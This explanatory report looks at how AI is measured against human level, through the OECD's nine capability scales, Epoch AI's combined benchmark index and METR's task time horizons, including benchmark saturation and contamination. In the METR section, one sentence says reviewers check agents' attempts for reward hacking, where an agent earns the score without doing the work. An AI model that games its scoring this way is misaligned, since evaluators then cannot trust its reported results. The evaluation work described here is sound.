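# Expert ratings, benchmarks and task time horizons as measures of how far AI is from human level

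## Expert judgment: the OECD's nine capability scales

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its progress by how far it is from human level, meaning performance equal to that of people on the same work. This description is incomplete unless they say which people, because an average adult, a skilled worker and a leading expert perform at very different levels.

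Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers give to many AI models to compare their scores. A score of 80% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the measured result of people on the same tasks, and without construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, explains in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* that asking people to count the objects in a picture tests their counting, but giving the same task to an AI system tests whether it can recognise objects. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure predicts results on something else, such as paid work.

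Three kinds of measure dominate the discussion of how far AI is from human level. Expert panels, such as the OECD's, rate AI on descriptive scales. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent (a model that acts in steps, using tools) can finish, measured by how long they take a human expert. The only ratings the OECD has published put AI at level 2 or 3 of 5, while index scores and task lengths kept rising fast through 2026.

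### How the scales work

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. Each of the nine indicators is a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The levels in between mark differences in kind, such as moving from a tidy setting to a cluttered one. The work took five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. A tenth scale, for consciousness, exists in draft, but the OECD left it out of the release.

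The experts rate AI at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. They consider any type of AI, including large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), older programs that follow explicit logical rules, and robots. A rating therefore describes the best that the field can do, and the nine ratings may reflect the abilities of different systems. The OECD writes that each scale would ideally rest on formal tests with comparable results for people and machines. Many areas have no such tests, so the experts also use competitions and analyses of individual systems, and fill the remaining gaps with their own judgment.

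How much the experts had to rely on their own judgment varies greatly between scales. For Vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half of them at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also collected judgments on 32 component abilities from the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. For Creativity, there was no comprehensive benchmark. The level 3 rating relies on AlphaZero, Google's 2017 game-playing program, which found strategies that surprised human players. The OECD calls LLMs "typical level 2 systems" on the same scale.

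The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Main evidence | What held AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of task | Analytical reasoning; invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Example systems, few benchmarks | No body or identity; weak social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests, example systems | Brittleness on problems in everyday language |
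| Creativity | 3 | Example systems | No intentions or self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks for language models | Judging its own knowledge; unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems work | No learning in real time |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications, 32 component abilities | Large changes in lighting and objects |
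| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks | Clutter and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops, interviews | Multi-step tasks; working with people |

### Problem solving at level 2

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the Problem solving scale. At level 1, a system handles problems that someone has already put into precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints. At level 2, in the OECD's full descriptor, the problem is "described using conventional domain abstractions". At level 3, it is "described in everyday terms", like the word problems in school and university tests. A mechanics problem at level 2 might give masses, angles and a coefficient of friction. At level 3, it would describe a ladder slipping down a wall, and the solver would have to work out which quantities matter. Level 3 also includes social and ethical reasoning about situations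 that someone describes directly. At level 4, the system has to notice for itself that there is a problem to solve in a complex social setting. Level 5 covers messy real-world problems that span several fields and interact with other problems.

The experts rated AI at level 2 because of symbolic programs. Some of these search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, as in logistics planning. Others, called model checkers, test whether a design can ever enter a forbidden state. The authors acknowledge that these programs are superhuman in their own domains, yet they rate only 2 out of 5. The scale measures what kind of problem a system can take on and how much of the framing someone else has done for it, but mostly not how hard a problem of that kind it can solve.

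LLMs fitted the scale badly. They accept problems in ordinary language, which is a level 3 feature, but Forbus and Kyllonen judged them brittle and "more at level 1 in the kinds of problems they can handle". The experts judged the preview version of o1 similarly. It was the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### The case for the scales

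The OECD's main argument is that human abilities are stable. Benchmarks without a human baseline go out of date as models reach the maximum score, while a framework based on human abilities should stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. Survey evidence supports the premise that abilities are stable. The OECD compared surveys from the 1990s and the 2010s and found that the spread of adult literacy skills had changed only marginally, on average, across 19 countries and economies.

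The scales also cover abilities that text-based tests cannot measure. In Manipulation, unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task and helping a person to dress is level 5. In Social interaction, attracting a waiter's attention is level 4. A great many jobs consist of such tasks, which someone who looked only at exams and coding tests could easily forget. A minister or a school inspector can also read the descriptors without knowing what any benchmark contains. The OECD proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible mark of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the whole range of human cognitive and social abilities.

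The argument from coverage seems the strongest. The argument from stability holds only for the top of each scale. Human ability fixes level 5, but the experts set the levels below it largely by what had been easy or hard for AI up to 2024, and the order of difficulty can change. Level 5 also represents different standards of human ability on different scales. In Creativity it means world-class creators, with the general population one level down. In Manipulation it means a skilled human, and in Vision it means human vision. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the problems it has to fix.

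Simplifying the scales for readability can also distort them. In the short version of the Language scale, AI at level 3 shows "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", but the full descriptor includes only "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning". A policy maker who reads only the summary table will think AI is more capable than the specialists described.

### Four difficulties with the ratings

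All nine ratings fall at level 2 or 3. The OECD calls this "an indirect consequence of our approach", which put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. A panel that drew up scales this way in 2015 would probably have placed that year's AI near the middle too. "Level 3 of 5" therefore does not mean three-fifths of the way to human level, and the steps need not be equal in size. A second rating on the same scale would be far more informative than the first, because it would show movement against fixed descriptions.

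The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. The OECD's overview requires a system to possess "most aspects" of the capability at that level, consistently and reliably, while its chapter on method says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. The chapter on method adds that a specific system may lack some aspects and that the scales reflect the general state of the art. This may reconcile the two rules, but the choice between them still affects the Language rating. The experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and awarded level 3 because the models had most of what it describes. Under a strict "all aspects" rule, the same evidence gives level 2. One shortcoming the experts counted against LLMs, the inability to learn dynamically, is not part of level 3, since dynamic adaptation first appears in the descriptor for level 5.

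Comparing levels across scales is risky because a single technical advance could currently count as a middling step on one scale and the last step to human equivalence on another. Solving hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present false statements as facts, is at level 5 on the Knowledge, learning and memory scale. Critical thinking is also at level 5 on the Language scale, but critically evaluating one's own knowledge is at level 3 on the Metacognition scale. The OECD concedes that it may need to harmonise these levels.

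The most serious problem with the ratings is that they are two years old, and AI has changed more since then than the scales can easily accommodate. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture concerns how closely any efficient method can approximate the best answer to a large class of optimisation problems, and specialists had worked on it for years. Even if the 2024 judgment that LLMs handled level 1 kinds of problem was right at the time, it is out of date after this result.

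Yet the proof does not by itself raise the Problem solving rating, because a mathematical conjecture, however hard, is already stated in the "conventional domain abstractions" of level 2. For mathematics and science, other evidence easily supports level 3. Current models can handle word problems like those in standardised tests, which are much simpler than research mathematics but are stated in plain prose, and the old criticism that models are brittle mostly no longer applies there. Models therefore meet that part of the level 3 descriptor. The rest concerns intentions, emotions and moral questions, on which a proof has no bearing. A new panel would find it hard to withhold level 3 under the "most aspects" rule, but under "all aspects" it would first need good evidence on social reasoning.

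The proof also casts doubt on the order of the levels. On the Knowledge, learning and memory scale, household tasks are an example of level 4 and scientific research is an example of level 5. Proving an open conjecture is scientific research, but it did not require the ability to do household tasks. A machine can evidently do some of the work at the top of a scale without reaching the level below.

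### Updates and the AI Exposure Measure

The OECD expected its ratings to go out of date and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned a standing panel of experts who would answer monthly survey questions about AI's capabilities, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. A workshop on new tests for the levels that lack them was scheduled for 2026, with development to begin in 2027. There is little public sign of the update or the panel. In June 2026 the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed neither a re-rating nor survey results, and in July the OECD was still presenting the indicators as a beta.

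In May 2026 the OECD published the AI Exposure Measure, which applies the scales to jobs. Its central component, the AI Capability Gap index, compares what an occupation requires on the nine scales with what AI can do on them. The OECD had set out the procedure in 2025. People who know the jobs judge which level of each capability a sample of occupations and tasks demands. Statistical inference and AI tools then extend those judgments to the tens of thousands of tasks in the standard American and European catalogues of occupations. The last step is to calculate the gap between the required level and AI's current level, with a small overall gap meaning high exposure. If a job needs level 4 in Social interaction and AI is at level 2, the gap on that scale is two levels.

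The gaps are smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in occupations that require contextual judgment, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reported that the comparison covers roughly 900 occupations and that the gap had "effectively closed" for office and administrative support workers, such as billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers.

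That result changes how the original ratings should be read. Level 2 or 3 of 5 is a long way from human level when measured against the whole of human ability. But most work does not require level 5, and AI with those ratings is already almost at the level a billing clerk's job requires.

The index also shares the weaknesses of the scales. The OECD has published no ratings newer than those of November 2024, so the index appears to use those for AI. If so, it overstates the gap wherever AI has advanced since. Treating the distance from level 2 to 3 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5 would add a further error, because the levels were never designed as equal units. The OECD says that actual effects on employment will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

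### The record of earlier panels

The OECD had tried expert judgment before, on a more concrete task. Its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65 on everyday reading and arithmetic. In 2016 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether the AI of the day could answer each question, and in 2021 it repeated the exercise with 11 experts. The 2021 panel had to assume that developers had at most one year and one million dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test. Each expert rated each question from 0% (AI cannot do it) to 100% (it can), and the majority view determined the result. The experts disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD later brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI.

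The exercise worked fairly well for literacy. According to the majority of experts, AI could answer 55% of the questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021, when an average adult could answer 50%. The OECD found that at least two-thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. But individual experts' estimates of how much of the test AI could answer ranged from 46% to 100%.

The experts disagreed widely about AI's numeracy. Two-thirds of them agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions, and on only three once the OECD gave less weight to hesitant answers. Five experts gave average ratings between 0 and 20%, four gave averages between 80 and 100%, and the other six fell in between. The majority figure of 66% does not show this spread, and a single vote decided the result on many questions. Compared with the 2016 results, the figure also implied that AI had become worse at arithmetic,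 which the OECD called implausible.

The experts mostly agreed about the technology but disagreed about what they were rating. One question showed a salesperson's logbook and asked for the travel expenses due on her last trip. Some experts rated AI high because they reasoned that a system could learn to answer the question if it had enough similar tables to train on. Others rated it low because they had in mind a single system that could answer every question in the test. The OECD then revised the exercise, adding more examples and asking for a description of a single system that could do the whole test, and gave it to the four specialists. They found the instructions clear, but their ratings still differed, with one very low, one mostly positive and two in between. This time they disagreed about timing, since all four expected AI to master the test within about a year, but some counted that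 as a present ability and one did not.

This matters for the nine scales, where the experts had to judge far broader descriptions than a page from a logbook. The OECD's overview gives each rating as a single number and doesn't report how the experts split, so readers cannot tell whether the level of agreement was closer to that for literacy or for numeracy.

The panels also made forecasts for 2026. Three of the computer scientists in the first exercise projected AI's abilities for that year, according to the OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*. The experts in the second exercise expected AI to solve every literacy and numeracy question by then. No published test of a current model on the PIAAC questions seems to exist, so the forecast can't be scored exactly. Direct testing is feasible, though. For *Putting AI to the test*, the OECD ran OpenAI's GPT models on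 questions from PISA, its survey of 15-year-olds, and compared the results with the students'. Indirect evidence favours the forecasters, since models that settle open conjectures are unlikely to fail a question about a travel claim. But PIAAC also contains maps, charts and answers that one has to click or highlight, and solving every question is a strict standard. The pessimists of 2021 thought a general system for such tasks needed major technological advances. They may have been right, but the advances came quickly, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year after the panel had finished its ratings.

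## Benchmarks and Epoch AI's combined index

Benchmarks avoid the kind of disagreement that split the OECD's numeracy panel, because a scoring rule gives the same mark whoever applies it. They are also quick to repeat, so researchers can follow progress month by month without waiting for a panel to meet. The OECD criticises benchmark results for being hard to relate to real situations. Two other long-standing problems are that models reach the maximum score too soon and that the answers leak into training data.

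### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about a quarter of the problems in the three easier tiers. Later that year, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method exaggerated the gap. In 2026, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of abstract reasoning tests.

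A score of 98% shows that a model can do almost everything on a test, but not how much more it could do. How a score compares with human level also depends on the test. Forty exceptional mathematics students and subject experts, working in teams with internet access, together solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours, so a model can beat that result with most of the problems still unsolved. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a panel of ordinary people solves 98%, so human level is close to the maximum score.

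### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which raises the model's score without improving its ability. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keep 500. Each problem includes a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether it works.

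OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the less well-known being that many of the hidden tests were flawed. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a specific function name, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. With about 82 of the 500 problems flawed, a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

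The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the problem did not specify and linked it to a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the task's exact wording for some problems. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

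The evidence of exposure is convincing, because a model would not guess a programmer's comment word for word. The effect on scores is much less clear, because OpenAI published examples of recall but no count of the tasks each model remembered and no estimate of how many points this added. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming therefore depends on both exposure and flawed tests. These problems also make each other worse, since a model that has seen the answer has an advantage when passing a test requires a function name the task doesn't mention. OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure.

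### Construct validity

Even a new and secret test may measure the wrong thing. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of medical exams, which cover only a small part of what doctors do. To find out how common such problems are, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed benchmarks presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model reduced those to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its makers wanted to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the makers' conclusions.

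Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from whatever material was at hand, which can subtly distort the results. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder ones. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure.

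These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts an obscure benchmark as heavily as one that every developer reports. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, which is the review's most important finding for measuring how far AI is from human level.

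### How the index links different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is mainly an answer to saturation. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts students who sat different exams on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the original version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

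performance = σ(α[C − D])

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes as capability rises above or falls below that point.

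Epoch AI illustrates this with two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, 4.6 × 0.08 is about 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59% on the curve. On ARC-AGI, 4.6 × 0.21 is about 0.97, which gives 72%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper test therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply but saturates sooner.

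The fitting procedure uses only the scores, and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all of them at once. This works because some models have taken more than one test. In Epoch AI's data for three mathematics tests, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where it got 17%. GPT-5 has scores on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition exam, and on FrontierMath, but none on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini took both GSM8K (91%) and the mock exam (7%). Its results show how much harder the exam is than the word problems, which makes it possible to compare Llama 2-7B with GPT-5 even though they have no test in common. Hundreds of such links allow the index to compare models released years apart.

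Ho and colleagues fitted their version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was meant to improve the estimates of uncertainty.

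The index has no maximum, but it needs new tests that the best models cannot yet fully solve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's ability. If test developers cannot keep up with the best models, the index will become less precise for those models before it stops working.

### The scores in 2026

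According to Epoch AI, the top score on its combined index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. The extrapolated trend line reaches 166 in late September 2026 and 169 in early December.

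GPT-6 Astra entered the index at 166, almost exactly on that line. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change without any change to the model. Since the intervals are several points wide, a lead of one or two points means little. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places. However, neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in a trial on staff work described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

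Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is a position relative to those two models. Unlike an IQ of 100, which is the average of a human population, an ECI of 100 or 166 doesn't correspond to any group of people, so these scores don't measure how far a model is from human level.

### What the index does not repair

The index treats contaminated scores like any others. If every leading model has been trained on a test, the index will mostly underestimate the test's difficulty, and comparisons between those models should suffer little. If only some developers have trained on it, the index will rate their models too highly. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the best closed ones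 than they are.

The index also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it can only choose from those that exist, and some are poor. In October 2026 it published verdicts on four benchmarks and, as Mantell and Stewart reported, judged three of them flawed. Its own FrontierMath also needed corrections, which, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Errors like these do limited damage to an index that compares models with each other, because the procedure can treat them as extra difficulty, but they would do more damage to a comparison with people.

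The index also puts many skills on a single scale. Epoch AI's finding that 17 benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.73 supports this (1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically). The correlation was nearly as high between tests of different kinds as between similar ones. But Epoch AI warns that data covering a long period makes tests look more alike than they are for the models of any one year, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

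Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the common factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. Once that factor is removed, a weaker pattern remains, on the border of statistical significance, in which some models do well on computer tasks that take many steps but worse on vision and advanced mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most strongly, hence the name "Claudiness".

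The second pattern is small, but it affects how to interpret the first. Models may have a single deep ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would produce similar tables of scores. A rise in the index should carry over to work that no benchmark covers in the first case, but it might not in the second. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Newer models' scores point the same way, since whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 is ahead depends on the kind of work. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on one for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

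Finally, the size of a point is partly a convention. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals, like those of IQ, follow from the assumptions of the statistical model. The objection seems right, and it weakens the comparison of 14 points a year with 6. A stretched scale with a differently shaped curve could fit the same scores and show a different acceleration, although it would rank the models in the same order.

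### Adding people to the scale

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an attempt to add the human reference point that the index lacked. It rebuilt the index with nine groups of people as additional test-takers, using each group's scores on whichever benchmarks it had taken. The groups range from average people through skilled generalists (educated people outside their own field) to domain experts and top performers, and also include committees and two groups of high-school students.

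People and models cannot be placed on a single scale of ability, because they find different tasks hard. Science and engineering graduates solve 98% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly educated people from other fields get 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do poorly on the puzzles and well on the science questions. To use a single scale, the Lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

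It therefore gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and every benchmark four weights for how much it draws on each ability. A weighted sum of the abilities replaces C in the formula, and the curve starts at the score that guessing would produce. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The Lab named the four axes afterwards, by looking at which benchmarks depended almost entirely on one of them. This version predicted scores that the Lab had held back much better than the single line did. The results describe the end of August 2026:

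| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below domain experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no recent model has taken the tests that define this axis |

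The science result is less impressive than it looks. On one set of chemistry questions, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, and no one would have trusted a 2023 model to run a laboratory. The Lab concludes that these benchmarks mostly reward breadth of recall. On Fluid Intelligence, it expected models to catch up with domain experts by spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came after the data used for that forecast, and suggests that the date was too late.

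The placement of the human groups is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the procedure produced different axes until the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models are about to pass every human group on agentic work but are still below the average person on Fluid Intelligence. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the scores are not enough to determine which placement is right.

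Better human baselines would help most. Some existing ones rest on very few people. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the skilled-generalist baseline is one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics, and the domain-expert baseline is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Baselines for agentic work are worse, because the benchmarks that define the axis have no human scores in the Lab's data. OSWorld is the only test of computer use that has a human score, and people unfamiliar with the software completed 72.4% of its tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, but that is a later version of the test, so the similar scores do not show that the model has matched those people.

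## Task length: METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, includes people in its measure from the start, whereas the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to add them to an index that Epoch AI had built without them. METR times skilled workers on a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which an AI agent fails half the time. That length, measured in human working time, is the agent's 50% time horizon.

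Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because individual benchmarks saturate quickly and lack a common unit for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. Task length is a sensible proxy for difficulty because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, as METR (2025) explained in a shorter post of the same title.

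### From timed people to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less; one example is choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take from one minute to about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In this group, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven tasks are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

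METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task, so one slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes.

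An agent then attempts each task six times. It uses a scaffold, which is software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. A program scores the attempts, and METR's reviewers check them for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = σ(β[log₂ h − log₂ t])

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people rather than on models' scores.

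Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fivefold difference that is typical in the 2025 paper. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 24 minutes and even at two hours, so making a task five times longer divides the odds by four. Five times longer is 2.32 doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.82. An eight-hour task is two doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so the odds are about 1 to 3.3 and the agent should succeed 23% of the time. On the same curve, the agent has a 99% chance of success at a task length of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

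### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Giving an agent more of the same work does not lengthen its horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

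The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the others. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them, so the horizon understates its usefulness on those tasks and overstates it on the rest.

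An agent that succeeds 50 per cent of the time isn't obviously worse than a contractor hired for the same job. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The comparison is rough, since people could give up or run out of time, while the agents had no time limit.

METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, require little background knowledge, and have results that a program can check. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic scoring rule.

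### How the results changed

The first chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR has revised its methods and tasks several times since then:

| Date | What METR changed | Longest 50% horizon (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First suite of 170 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes |
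| January 2026 | Larger suite of 228 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| March 2026 | Correction to the curve fitting | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| May 2026 | Warning about results above 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks | Recent models including GPT-6 Astra, about a work week |

The January revision shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks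 probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The new suite also had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of them, probably in part because human attempts were limited to eight hours. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Two days later, Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), but advised against taking the number literally. In January, she had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

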